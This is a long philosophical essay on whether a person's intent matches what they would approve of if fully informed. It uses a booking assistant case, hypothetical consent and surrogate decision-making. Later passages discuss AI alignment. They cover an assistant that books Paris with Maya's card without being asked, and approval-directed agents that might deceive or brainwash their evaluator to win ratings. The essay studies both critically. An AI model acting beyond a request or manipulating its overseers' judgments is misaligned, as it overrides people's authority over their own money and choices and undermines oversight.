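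Paul's main real-life example is parenthood. Some new parents find roughly what they expected, some find that the joy doesn't make up for the difficulty, and others are surprised but become people who welcome the change. Suppose a couple ask an estate agent for a one-bedroom flat because they don't want children. Their meaning is clear, but what they would approve of if fully informed is much less clear. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard that a legal intervention should make people better off by their own lights gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. If the couple would be equally content with or without children, their informed approval would go to a family house or to the flat depending on which life they had lived, even though they asked only for the flat.

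Some philosophers think Paul overstates how little people can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that anyone who learns enough this way has already had the relevant transformative experience, so becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. Kind argues that the difference is one of degree, and that someone with a good imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to parenthood.

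Kind may be right about knowledge, but that may not help the case for convergence much. Imagining parenthood vividly enough to know what it is like might itself change what a person wants, as Williams noticed about imagining a hoped-for outcome. A defender of convergence needs a person who has the knowledge but whose wants have not yet changed. Crockett lists it as an open question whether the change in knowledge has to come before the change in wants or whether the two can happen together. Crockett also mentions that people may lose their grasp of what life was like before a transformation. If so, new parents are in one respect worse informed about the couple who wanted the flat than the couple were themselves.

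### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test relies on the person answering accurately, and it is least reliable when what they want changes most. New parents who love their life may wrongly say they always wanted it. Fred would sincerely say he meant to protect people from Steve. Lonnie had two purposes, and the facts about milk affect them differently.

Even Maya's case is less clear than it first looked, because she might read the message and say, "Well, in that case, forget it." The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) describes a theory by the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that allows for this reply. On their view, a desire relates a person to both what they want and a condition under which the desire applies. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. For example, a child may want Santa to have a nice Christmas,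 but that desire is cancelled if there is no Santa. The same happens when somebody wants an ice cream later if they still feel like one, and then is no longer in the mood.

Maya may have wanted to go to the lunch only if her sister wanted her there. If so, her request had a tacit limit, the ticket fell outside what she meant, and her informed refusal matches her intent. To find out, somebody would have to ask her before she read the message, "And if your sister didn't want you there?" If she answers, "Then of course I wouldn't go," the condition was part of the request. If she answers, "I'd go anyway, she's my sister," it was not, and if she later reads the message and can't face the lunch, she has changed her mind. If she says she has no idea, there may be no fact about whether she meant her request to apply when she wasn't welcome, just as there was none about the window or the aisle.

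Like the friend's question to Fred about box B, this question goes to the person who made the request, so it improves on the original test. But the assistant could hardly ask it without revealing what it needs to keep hidden.

The wish for an ice cream shows that some desires have a condition a little like this: "provided that I would still want this if I knew everything." A defender of constitutive convergence might go further and attach that condition to every request. No fact could then make intent and informed approval differ, because any fact that turned the person against the request would cancel it. But suppose someone says, "Don't tell me who won the match, I'm watching it tonight." If he knew everything, he would know the score and have no use for the request. A friend who concluded that the request had lapsed, and read out the score, would have badly misunderstood him.

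### Advice from the informed self

Railton calls the actual person A and the fully informed version A+. He avoids this problem by asking what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ presumably has no wish for more information, since there is none left to learn, but A may badly need some. A football fan who knows the score can still want his ignorant self to watch the match in suspense, so his informed approval on this question matches what he meant. The change also allows for Lonnie's tastes, because Lonnie-Plus knows and considers how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids.

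It doesn't settle what to do about the train. If informed Maya were asked what she would want for the Maya who hasn't seen the message, she might say "Keep her at home" or "Let her go and enjoy the cake." Either answer would be advice about Maya's good, which is the subject of Railton's theory. He offers no theory of what people mean by their requests. He also warns that giving somebody all this information may alter the wants one is trying to measure, and that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside.

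Railton's account suggests a reason to prefer the evidential claim to the constitutive one. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear liquids, not the other way around. He compares this to radioactive decay. If the objective probability that a sample of uranium decays at a certain rate is one fifth, an ideally informed person will judge it to be one fifth, but the judgment doesn't make it so. By the same reasoning, informed Fred picks box B because Fred wants a diamond, so the choice is evidence of a purpose Fred already had.

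Yudkowsky's rule that human helpers should stop where a friend would no longer readily agree has a different aim. He proposes it because people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good." The rule would stop a human travel agent from booking the horrible hotel if the user would indignantly deny wanting to break up. It wouldn't stop the assistant from leaving Maya's seat unbooked, since she would readily agree to stay at home once she saw the message. A single sentence can make someone drop a goal as easily as it can correct how they pursue it, so ready agreement doesn't separate information that changes the goal from information that corrects the means.

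The *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a scale in AI alignment research, ranks systems by how well they understand their users. At the bottom, a system told to cure a patient's cancer may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, because it can't predict that the user would object. Systems higher up can predict what people generally dislike, point out results the user doesn't seem to expect, or use a psychological model to work out what the user means. At the next level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean," the system identifies information that might change the user's mind. It should then warn the user rather than act on its guess, unless there is good reason to trust its model a great deal. Only a system at the top level does what the user would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the system.

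The name "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" implies that people intend what they would approve of if fully informed, but the advice to warn them works whether or not the two match. Even if the assistant were certain how Maya would react to the message, it would still be predicting a decision she hasn't made, and under OpenAI's October 2026 guidance on the angry email, such a prediction isn't permission to act. So a perfect model couldn't skip the warning, as someone could argue if its only purpose were to guard against a wrong guess. Railton's question, Yudkowsky's limit and the warning are all sensible guidance for a helper when intent and informed approval differ, but they don't make the two match.

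Warnings also have limits. The porter can tell Lonnie about the milk in one sentence, but Fred will deny that he hates Steve, and no one can tell the man at the window what it is like to be a vampire. If a system nearly always guesses right, its users may stop checking and miss the few guesses that are wrong. To warn Maya, her assistant would have to disclose a private message and hurt her feelings. If it does tell her and she replies "Don't book it," that becomes her request and the assistant should leave the seat unbooked, but until then she has asked for a seat on the 9 a.m. train.

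## Cases where people approve of what they never intended

Suppose that instead of booking the 9 a.m. train, Maya's assistant asks her sister whether she would swap the birthday lunch for a weekend in Paris with Maya. Her sister says yes, and the assistant pays for the trip with Maya's card. Maya can afford it, and she is delighted when she finds out on Friday evening. Nothing more she could learn about the hotel, the price or her sister would change that. In symbols, A(p, i, o) = 1 for the weekend in Paris, but M(p, r, o) = 0, because she asked for a train ticket to get to a lunch.

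Maya's goal was the lunch. Someone who thinks informed approval matches intention might object that her real purpose was to spend time with her sister, which Paris achieves better. But if the assistant may replace the lunch with that more general goal, it could just as well replace it with her happiness, and then it could treat every request as a request to be made happy.

People can approve of things they never intended because their standard for approval is low, because the result is better than what they asked for, or because the result itself makes them glad of it.

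### Many options pass the test

Suppose the assistant has ten options, and a fully informed Maya would rate each from 0 to 100 for how much it would please her. She would approve of any option she rated 50 or more.

| Option | Rating | Approved? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Paris with her sister | 95 | Yes | No |
| Seat on the 9 a.m. train, plus theatre tickets for two that evening | 85 | Yes | No |
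| Seat on the 9 a.m. train, plus flowers for her sister | 80 | Yes | No |
| Lunch moved to Maya's own city | 75 | Yes | No |
| Ordinary seat on the 9 a.m. train | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Hamper sent to her sister, with a video call during lunch | 55 | Yes | No |
| No booking at all | 15 | No | No |
| First-class seat at ten times the fare | 10 | No | No |
| Seat on a train that arrives after lunch | 5 | No | No |
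| Ordinary seat, paid for with her sister's card | 0 | No | No |

If we pick one of the ten at random, the chance that Maya intended it is one in ten. If we then learn that she would approve of it, the chance rises to

P(intended | approved) = P(approved | intended) × P(intended) / P(approved) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

or one in six. So approval is some evidence of intent, but an assistant that chose at random among the options she would approve of would do something she hadn't asked for five times out of six. Disapproval is much more informative here, because she intended none of the four options she would reject. Unless some fact turned her against the ordinary seat, as her sister's message would, the assistant could safely use informed approval to rule options out.

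A stricter standard barely helps. If Maya approved only of options rated 60 or more, she would exclude the hamper and the chance would rise to one in five. If she approved only of options rated above 70, she would also exclude the ordinary seat but would still approve of Paris.

These numbers depend on what the helper can do. Fred's friend could only hand over one of two boxes, and someone at a ticket machine can't do much to please Maya except buy the ticket. An assistant with her bank card, her calendar and her sister's phone number can do hundreds of things she would be glad of. The numbers also depend on the request. If Maya had written, "Do whatever you think best for my sister's birthday," all six approved options would fall within what she meant, and approval would match intent for every option on this list.

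### Better than what they asked for

Maya would rate four of the unintended options above the seat she asked for. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) describes a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may later be happy about the money without thinking the parent's decision was justified. So whether the informed child approves depends on whether we ask about the result or the decision.

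The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) distinguishes *antecedent* from *actual* interest, which explains why the two answers differ. It is in a gambler's antecedent interest to back the horse that offers the best odds, even if it loses. Backing the winner is in his actual interest, even if the bet was silly. An informed self who knows the outcome will tend to judge by actual interest, but people make requests before they know the outcome. If the child's grandmother had asked the parent to look after the fund, she might be thrilled to find four times as much money in it, but she wouldn't have meant for the parent to gamble it all on slot machines.

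Asking whether the person approves of the decision resolves the college fund case but not the Paris case. Maya may be easy-going enough to think the assistant was right to book the weekend, even though she didn't ask for it.

### Results that make people glad of them

Some results change what a person cares about, so that they become glad of something they would not have chosen. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning looks sound, but a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could use it to conclude that she should have one now, because she knows she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman assumes that the girl should wait, and asks where the girl's reasoning goes wrong.

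Both inferences seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge their value. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. Harman argues that the principle for desires is false, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. A woman who had a child at fourteen can accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish that she had, because she loves her child. She didn't have that reason before she had the child.

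The future parents in Paul's example cannot know what parenthood is like, but the problem here would remain even if the girl could predict everything about her later life, including how glad she would be that she had the baby. If she waited and had a son called Tommy in her twenties, she would be glad of that too, because Tommy would not have existed if she had had a baby at fourteen.

Picking whichever option would make the person gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, is only just making ends meet, and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she had a fifth, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would be of having stopped at four, because love arouses stronger feelings than prudence does.

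Harman asks what people should do, but her cases also bear on what they intend. Suppose Mary asks a pharmacist for contraceptive pills, and he gives her sugar pills because he expects she would come to love a fifth child deeply. He may be right, and a few years later Mary may be unable to wish that the child didn't exist, even if she never forgives him. That wouldn't mean she had been asking for a baby when she requested the pills.

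Later gladness is evidence of earlier intent only if it is more likely when the person intended the result than when they didn't. Maya would approve of the one option she intended and of five of the nine she didn't, so she is 1.8 times as likely to approve of an option if she intended it. Her approval therefore raises the odds that she intended an option from 1:9 to 1:5, which is the one-in-six chance given earlier. If Mary would be just as glad of a child she hadn't planned as of one she had, the ratio is 1, and her gladness is no evidence of what she intended.

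Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad one did something is usually a good reason to believe one should do it. When finishing a paper is better than seeing a film, for example, that explains both why someone will be glad she finished it and why she should finish it. The inference fails when the gladness would come from loving somebody, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

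Howard is more suspicious. She thinks predicted gladness justifies nothing until we compare it with how the person would feel under the alternatives. She retells the story of an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him," had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. A Fratellini with sound legs would presumably be horrified by the idea. The comparison casts doubt on the clown's gratitude, but it doesn't help in Mary's case, because she would be glad either way.

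In *Précis of The View from Here*, R. Jay Wallace (2016) calls this kind of gladness *affirmation*, an "intention-like preference" that something in the past should not have been otherwise. Regret is the opposite preference. He argues that loving someone commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. A young mother who loves her child is therefore committed to affirming her decision to conceive, though this doesn't justify the decision in retrospect.

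Wallace thinks that our attachments may commit us to affirming atrocities, if the people we love would not have existed without them. Suppose Maya's grandparents met as refugees. On his view, her love for her sister commits her to affirming the war that drove her grandparents from their homes, but she can't have intended a war that ended before she was born. A defender of convergence may take encouragement from the phrase "intention-like", which suggests that approving of a past event is much like intending a future one. But *Can We Intend the Past?* (2017), a reply to Wallace, argues that the idea of an intention-like attitude to the past is confused, because people who affirm or regret an event no longer treat it as a matter of choice.

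### What an intention settles

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes people as "planning creatures" who decide in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options. Maya may have liked the coach as much as the train. Once she has decided on the train, she can stop comparing timetables and ask a neighbour to feed the cat on Saturday.

Intentions also have to be consistent with one another. Bratman can want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Approval is like desire in this respect. Maya would approve of a Saturday night in Paris and of one at the theatre near her sister's home, and it wouldn't be irrational for her to approve of both.

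Bratman takes the point further with a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and he wins a reward for hitting either, but he knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He sensibly tries for both and hits one. If he had intended to hit that target, he must also have intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to have two intentions he knew to be incompatible. But the man isn't being irrational, so Bratman concludes that he hit the target intentionally without having intended to hit that particular one. A person can therefore try for a result, and be glad to get it, without having the kind of intention that settles a plan.

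Plans also let people coordinate. By making a request, Maya shares part of her plan with the assistant, which may then do certain things in her name, such as paying for the seat and telling her sister when to expect her. Maya can rely on the plan too. Until she hears about Paris, she will keep arranging her weekend around a lunch, perhaps by agreeing to work on Sunday. If her brother had bought the sisters a weekend in Paris as a present, nobody would ask whether Maya had meant him to, because he would be acting in his own name and spending his own money.

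### Consent that nobody gave

The assistant might reply that Maya would have agreed to Paris if it had asked her. John Rawls made a political version of this argument when he defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," rather than a pale form of an actual one.

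He imagines two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to the suggestion if it had come up before the game. But this only shows that the suggestion is fair, and its fairness would be just as good an argument without the imaginary agreement. In another example, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he discovers what it is worth. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

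Dworkin accepted that hypothetical agreement can matter when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have consented to a transfusion, that shows which way he was inclined at the time, and he loses nothing by not being asked. Maya might also have agreed to Paris if asked on the evening she wrote. That would make the booking less objectionable, although the assistant, unlike the doctor, could have asked her.

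Maya's approval still wouldn't make Paris what she meant. If someone had asked Wittgenstein's teacher what comes after 1000, he would have explained what his instruction already required. Maya, by saying "Yes, let's!", would have been accepting a new offer. Both answers are hypothetical, but only the teacher's is evidence of an intention he already had.

Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, challenge the view that a surrogate respects an incapacitated patient's autonomy by deciding as the patient would have decided. They examine why we let people make their own choices. Making a choice can feel good and help a person learn to choose, but only if they make it themselves. People often know their own interests best, but a surrogate has to guess where that knowledge would have led the patient. People are also responsible for the decisions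 they make themselves, so responsibility for a surrogate's decision falls on the surrogate.

Perhaps making one's own choices is good in itself. If so, deciding for a *competent* patient as he would have decided should preserve some of that good, yet it seems paternalistic. Broström and Johansson don't claim that their argument is conclusive, and they leave open whether surrogates should follow the rule for some other reason, such as the patient's interests. Their objections are even stronger against the assistant, because Maya is awake and it can reach her by phone.

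Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent up to a point against the objection, suggested by the poker example, that only the reasons behind an imaginary agreement matter. Enoch answers that an unconscious patient might have consented to a transfusion because she feared death, enjoyed life or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor may only need to know that she would have consented, not why.

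He then separates two concerns about autonomy. One is *nonalienation*, which means living by one's own deep commitments. Suppose two unconscious patients would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is worse to give the woman the transfusion, because her refusal expresses who she is, while the man may see his fear as something to overcome. A hypothetical refusal matters here, but how much depends on the reason for it.

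*Sovereignty* means having the final say. In Enoch's example, his daughter holds on to the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

Maya loves her sister, so a weekend in Paris hardly alienates her from her deep commitments. But how she spends her Saturday and her money is for her to decide, just as the salt is for Enoch to decide. He also mentions another philosopher's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

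Respecting a person's sovereignty still allows a little idealization. Enoch suggests that correcting an apparent mistake in a composer's score may respect her authority, unless she is there insisting that it isn't a mistake. This resembles giving Fred the box with the diamond, because the correction restores what she was trying to write. Adding a better melody wouldn't do that, even if she loved it.

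### Changing the question

Asking informed Maya which option she would *most* prefer doesn't save convergence. It rules out the hamper but selects Paris, and in Mary's case it may select the fifth child. The assistant could compare only the options that serve Maya's purpose within her tacit limits, which would exclude Paris, but to list those options it would already have to know what she meant.

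A more promising question is "Is this what you asked for?", where "asked for" covers what Maya meant as well as what she said. She would answer, "No, I asked for a train ticket, but this is wonderful!" She would say no to the flowers and the theatre tickets, and yes to the ordinary seat, so her answers would match her intent for all ten options. The question works even after she has read her sister's message, because she would still say yes to the seat.

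To answer, though, Maya has to remember what she meant and compare the option with it. Written out, the repaired claim is

M(p, r, o) = 1 if and only if p, under i, would judge that M(p, r, o) = 1

M appears on both sides. The claim is plausible as a rough description of how well people know what they meant, although in "choice blindness" experiments people have defended choices they never made. As an account of what it *is* to mean something, it is circular, because Maya can't understand the question unless she already has the concept her answer is supposed to explain.

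Her approval no longer matters either, since she would give the same answer about Paris whether she was delighted or furious, and however much she learned about the hotel.

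## How the verdict depends on which counterfactual is asked

Maya's answer about Paris depended on the question she was asked, and the question is only one of the choices that go into an idealization. "Would approve if informed" can therefore mean many different tests. Anyone who runs one has to decide which facts Maya learns, in what order and from whom, as well as how long she reflects and the timing. A message she finds on her own may hurt more than the same news from her mother, who can explain it. Whoever runs the test also has to decide whether Maya must choose the best option, approve of one, or merely not object to it.

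### One request, six idealizations

Suppose two of Maya's ends bear on the ticket: being with her sister and having a quiet Saturday. Taking the 9 a.m. train scores 100 out of 100 for the first and 20 for the second, since she can at least read on the way. Staying at home scores 0 and 100. If *w* is the weight she gives to being with her sister, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to quiet, then

seat = 100*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

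staying at home = 100(1 − *w*)

She chooses whichever scores higher. She approves of the seat if it scores at least 50 and objects if it scores below 30. Suppose also that her mother can explain that her sister wrote the unkind message in a bad week and has since asked twice whether Maya is coming.

| What Maya learns, and when she answers | *w* | Seat | Home | Chooses the seat? | Approves of it? | Objects to it? |
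|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is running; answers that evening | 0.7 | 76 | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The message; answers at once | 0.1 | 28 | 90 | No | No | Yes |
| The message, then the explanation; answers at once | 0.4 | 52 | 60 | No | Yes | No |
| The explanation, then the message; answers at once | 0.6 | 68 | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The message; answers after a month's thought | 0.2 | 36 | 80 | No | No | No |
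| The message, on the day after a happy lunch | 0.8 | 84 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |

Maya meant the same thing throughout, because she wrote her request before any of this happened. An assistant that booked whatever she would choose would buy the seat under three of the six idealizations. One that booked anything she would approve of would buy it under four, and one that booked anything she wouldn't object to would buy it under five.

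The weights are made up, and a less sensitive Maya might keep hers at 0.7 whatever she read. The table shows that verdicts can flip, but not how often they do. Still, the phrase "fully informed" doesn't specify which line of the table to use.

### Why order matters

Maya would stay at home if she read the message before hearing her mother's explanation, and take the train if she heard the explanation first, even though she would end up knowing the same things. One could call this a bias and say that a sensible Maya would reread the message in light of the explanation. That seems fair for two facts she can consider together, but less convincing for experiences.

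The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised this point in the 1990s against theories on which a person's good is what she would want with full information. To compare two lives properly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that she would have to sample them one after another, and that her reaction to each would depend on what she had already experienced. For example, part of living in a closed religious community is not knowing other ways of life, so someone who has already sampled a hundred others cannot find out what that is like. We could imagine wiping her memory between samples and restoring all the memories at the end, but she might not judge well after receiving them all at once.

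Rosati added that what people make of information depends on their character and what they already care about. Someone therefore has to decide which version of the person does the sampling, and the original person may have no reason to accept the judgment of the version that results.

Giving the person more facts doesn't stop their answer from depending on the order in which they learn them. Ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 different orders. For most requests, nearly all of those orders will lead to the same answer. For example, it makes no difference to a train passenger whether they hear the fare before the platform number. But anyone who claims that the answers converge has to show this for the request in question.

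### A few hours at a desk

In 2014, Christiano proposed an *approval-directed* agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action it expects its operator, Hugh, to rate highest on reflection. He had to decide how long Hugh's informed self should think. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

Christiano thought this limitation was worth accepting because mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly and Hugh soon notices, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

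The verdict depends on how Hugh rates actions as well as on what he knows. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1 per cent and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose instead that Hugh, knowing the same facts, gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse, and 0.999 to the detour whether or not the bridge would have held. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

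More time lets Hugh consider more, but Christiano worried that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk in ordinary conditions. Christiano hoped to move to wiser overseers gradually, because small changes are easier to predict.

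A time limit restricts how far someone can move from their present concerns by thinking, but not the effect of learning a fact. Maya needs less than a minute to read her sister's message, and a few hours later she may only be angrier.

### Today's evaluator or a later one

Someone who judges after the event knows how things turned out, but a helper trying to win that judgment has a reason to influence the judge. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski compared this with an older problem, as Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. A machine that maximizes the output of a utility function could edit the function to give a higher number. It has no reason to do so if it assesses plans with its current function, which gives that plan a low score. Similarly, a machine that maximizes a person's evaluation could deceive or brainwash the person,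 but a plan to brainwash them scores badly if they assess it as they are now.

Asking today's evaluator gives the right answer in several cases where the result itself makes people glad. Mary, who wants contraceptive pills, would today reject the pharmacist's plan to give her sugar pills, however much she might later love the child. The man who asked a friend to bolt the windows would reject a plan to let Dracula in. This test doesn't help in the Paris case, because Maya would be delighted to hear about Paris in advance.

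Demski saw two difficulties. The first is that a person cannot check every plan a capable machine considers. Byrnes thinks this could take billions or trillions of evaluations, so developers would have to train a substitute for the person, whose judgments may sometimes differ from the substitute's. The second is that today's evaluator may not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines a machine considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances," a phrase that would mean nothing to its supervisor. She could study until she understood it, but by then she would be a later evaluator too, and somebody would have taught her.

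Byrnes thinks people already do something like this. Suppose Alex admires a man who prizes honesty, and could win his praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. Though the trick would work, Alex imagines that the man as he is now would be appalled by it, which makes Alex less inclined to do it. Byrnes says he does not know whether a safe machine could be built to work the same way. Even if the evaluator judges the plan as she is now, somebody has to describe it to her, and a machine that searches through enough plans may find one whose description misleads her.

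Developers face the same choice when they train models on ratings that people give after seeing the results.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for judging how far a helper should trust an extrapolated wish. *Distance*, which distinguished the case of Fred's boxes from that of his wish to kill Steve, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow and nobody can narrow it down. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

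In Maya's case the distance is short throughout, because she would readily understand each of the six answers. If the question is what she would choose, the spread is as wide as it could be, since three idealizations favour the train and three favour staying at home. The spread is much narrower if the question is whether she would object. She would also be muddled if she would resent the assistant equally for leaving her without a ticket and for letting her go.

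Yudkowsky would accept an uncertain extrapolation more readily as grounds for forbidding something than for requiring it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anybody destroying existing cheesecake. When spread and muddle grow too large, his proposed AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way, rather than guessing.

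He was writing about the combined wishes of humanity, but the rule also suits a travel booking. It makes informed approval more useful as a veto than as an instruction, which fits what happened with Maya's ten options. The three measures still reflect only how well a helper can predict her approval. Maya didn't ask for Paris, but nearly every version of her who still likes her sister would be pleased with it, so that extrapolation has little spread, no muddle and hardly any distance.

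### "What the patient would have decided"

Doctors and families need a counterfactual when a patient can't decide for herself. The *substituted judgment standard* tells the person who decides for her, her *surrogate*, to make the decision she would have made if she had been competent. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that this offers little or no guidance, because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to suppose about her outlook and circumstances. Each way of filling the gap has some appeal, and each runs into trouble:

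- *As she was when last competent.* Many patients decline slowly, so her most recent competent judgment may have been among her worst.
- *As she was at the height of her powers.* Her decisions then also depended on circumstances that have since passed, and it isn't obvious why that period should govern this one.
- *As she characteristically was.* A man who was mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically have been unable to make up his mind at all.
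- *Under ideal conditions, or a mixture of her better ones.* No such patient ever existed, so it is hard to see how obeying her respects the autonomy of the one who did.

These versions can give different verdicts, and the standard itself provides no basis for choosing between them. In the thesis *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, Broström (2007) concludes that supporters of the standard must either defend one way of completing it or explain why it needs no completion.

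One reply is to stop asking the hypothetical question. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, tell surrogates to choose whatever best promotes the life the patient actually valued. They treat a refusal of needles much as Enoch does. The surrogate has a strong reason to respect the refusal if it comes from religious conviction, but not if it comes from a fear the patient regretted and could not overcome. The surrogate should also ignore values the patient is known to have abandoned while competent.

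This replaces a question about the patient's hypothetical reaction with one about her history, much as one might ask what Maya's purpose was. Phillips and Wendler accept that several treatments may fit the patient's values equally well. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that their approach gives no guidance when two of those values conflict, and recommends that surrogates ask what they would decide if they held the patient's values.

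Its example is Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for rational inquiry and for his family. Late in life he became so anxious that he avoided even small decisions, and after a stroke he is permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have refused the respirator, while the anxious Phil would probably have left it running because the decision was too daunting. His daughter imagines caring about what her father cared about, uses her own judgment, and has the respirator withdrawn, without having to choose between the younger Phil and the anxious one.

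That replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because a more cautious daughter who understood Phil's values the same way might leave the respirator on. Even by the article's account, the decision isn't strictly the patient's and is at best "jointly autonomous".

Broström, in work with Johansson, gives a different answer. A surrogate who asks what the patient would have decided shows respect for her as someone with a perspective of her own. Respect rules out some ways of imagining her but leaves the other details open. On this account, a respectful surrogate who guesses wrong does no moral harm by the error alone. Asking is still worthwhile, but its value no longer depends on finding out what the patient wanted.

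The philosopher Daniel Brudney thinks the hypothetical answer should count for more with some patients than with others. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, describe two patients he contrasts, a devout, long-time Jehovah's Witness and a recent convert who isn't particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a transfusion if asked now. Brudney would treat the first patient's refusal as close to decisive, but the second's may carry relatively little weight. The underdetermination argument suggests one reason. The long-time believer would presumably have refused at any point over many years, so it matters less which version of her the surrogate imagines, whereas the convert might well have accepted the blood shortly before he converted.

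### When becoming informed changes the case

Sometimes the counterfactual changes the thing the person is supposed to judge. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope named the mistake of overlooking this the *conditional fallacy*. Someone commits it when they analyse a claim in terms of what would happen if a condition held, but overlook that the condition would itself change whether the claim was true.

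Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (2008) discusses the case of Brother Joseph Fox, drawing on an objection by Edward Wierenga. Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, fell into a coma during a hernia operation in 1979 and was left on a respirator with no chance of recovery. He had earlier agreed with a papal statement that doctors may withdraw a respirator only when the patient is deeply unconscious and the case is completely hopeless. One test for removing the respirator is whether he would consent if he were able to. But if he were able to consent, he would be conscious, so his own condition for removal would not be met and he would refuse. The test gives the wrong answer because it removes the unconsciousness that his approval depended on.

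A judge in a similar case tried to avoid this by imagining the patient briefly lucid and aware that he would soon fall back into the coma. But a patient who had just woken miraculously might beg his doctors to wait for it to happen again. Nagasawa therefore considers a version in which Fox is awake in an imaginary situation and says what should happen in the *actual* one, where he is unconscious. Railton made the same move when he asked what the informed self would want for the uninformed one.

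This repair gives the right result for Fox, but we know this only because he had stated his view beforehand. It gives no result for someone who has never been competent, such as Nagasawa's example of John Storar, a 52-year-old cancer patient with a mental age of about 18 months. There are many ways Storar might have been competent, and nothing in his life shows which comes closest to him. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that such repairs may solve the logical problem, but argue that they reflect too little understanding of why substituted judgment matters morally.

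### No privileged version

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He concluded that unless the various idealized versions happen to agree, none has the authority to settle what the person should value.

Full information doesn't settle whether to trust a person's approval, though it seems the natural candidate because it leaves him nothing to learn about the world. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can only compare to abstract jazz. The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. The larger self may have seen something precious or gone wrong, and more facts can't resolve which, because he already has them all. Facts also don't determine how he should settle conflicts among his own desires.

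Perhaps, then, we should choose the method based on people's present attitudes. But they may be torn about that too, and this approach leaves no room for them to be wrong about the method they favour now. Using their *idealized* attitudes would allow for mistakes, but then we would have to decide how to idealize those. It is also too easy for a method to produce a person who endorses it. Someone brainwashed into devotion to paperclips, for example, might well describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

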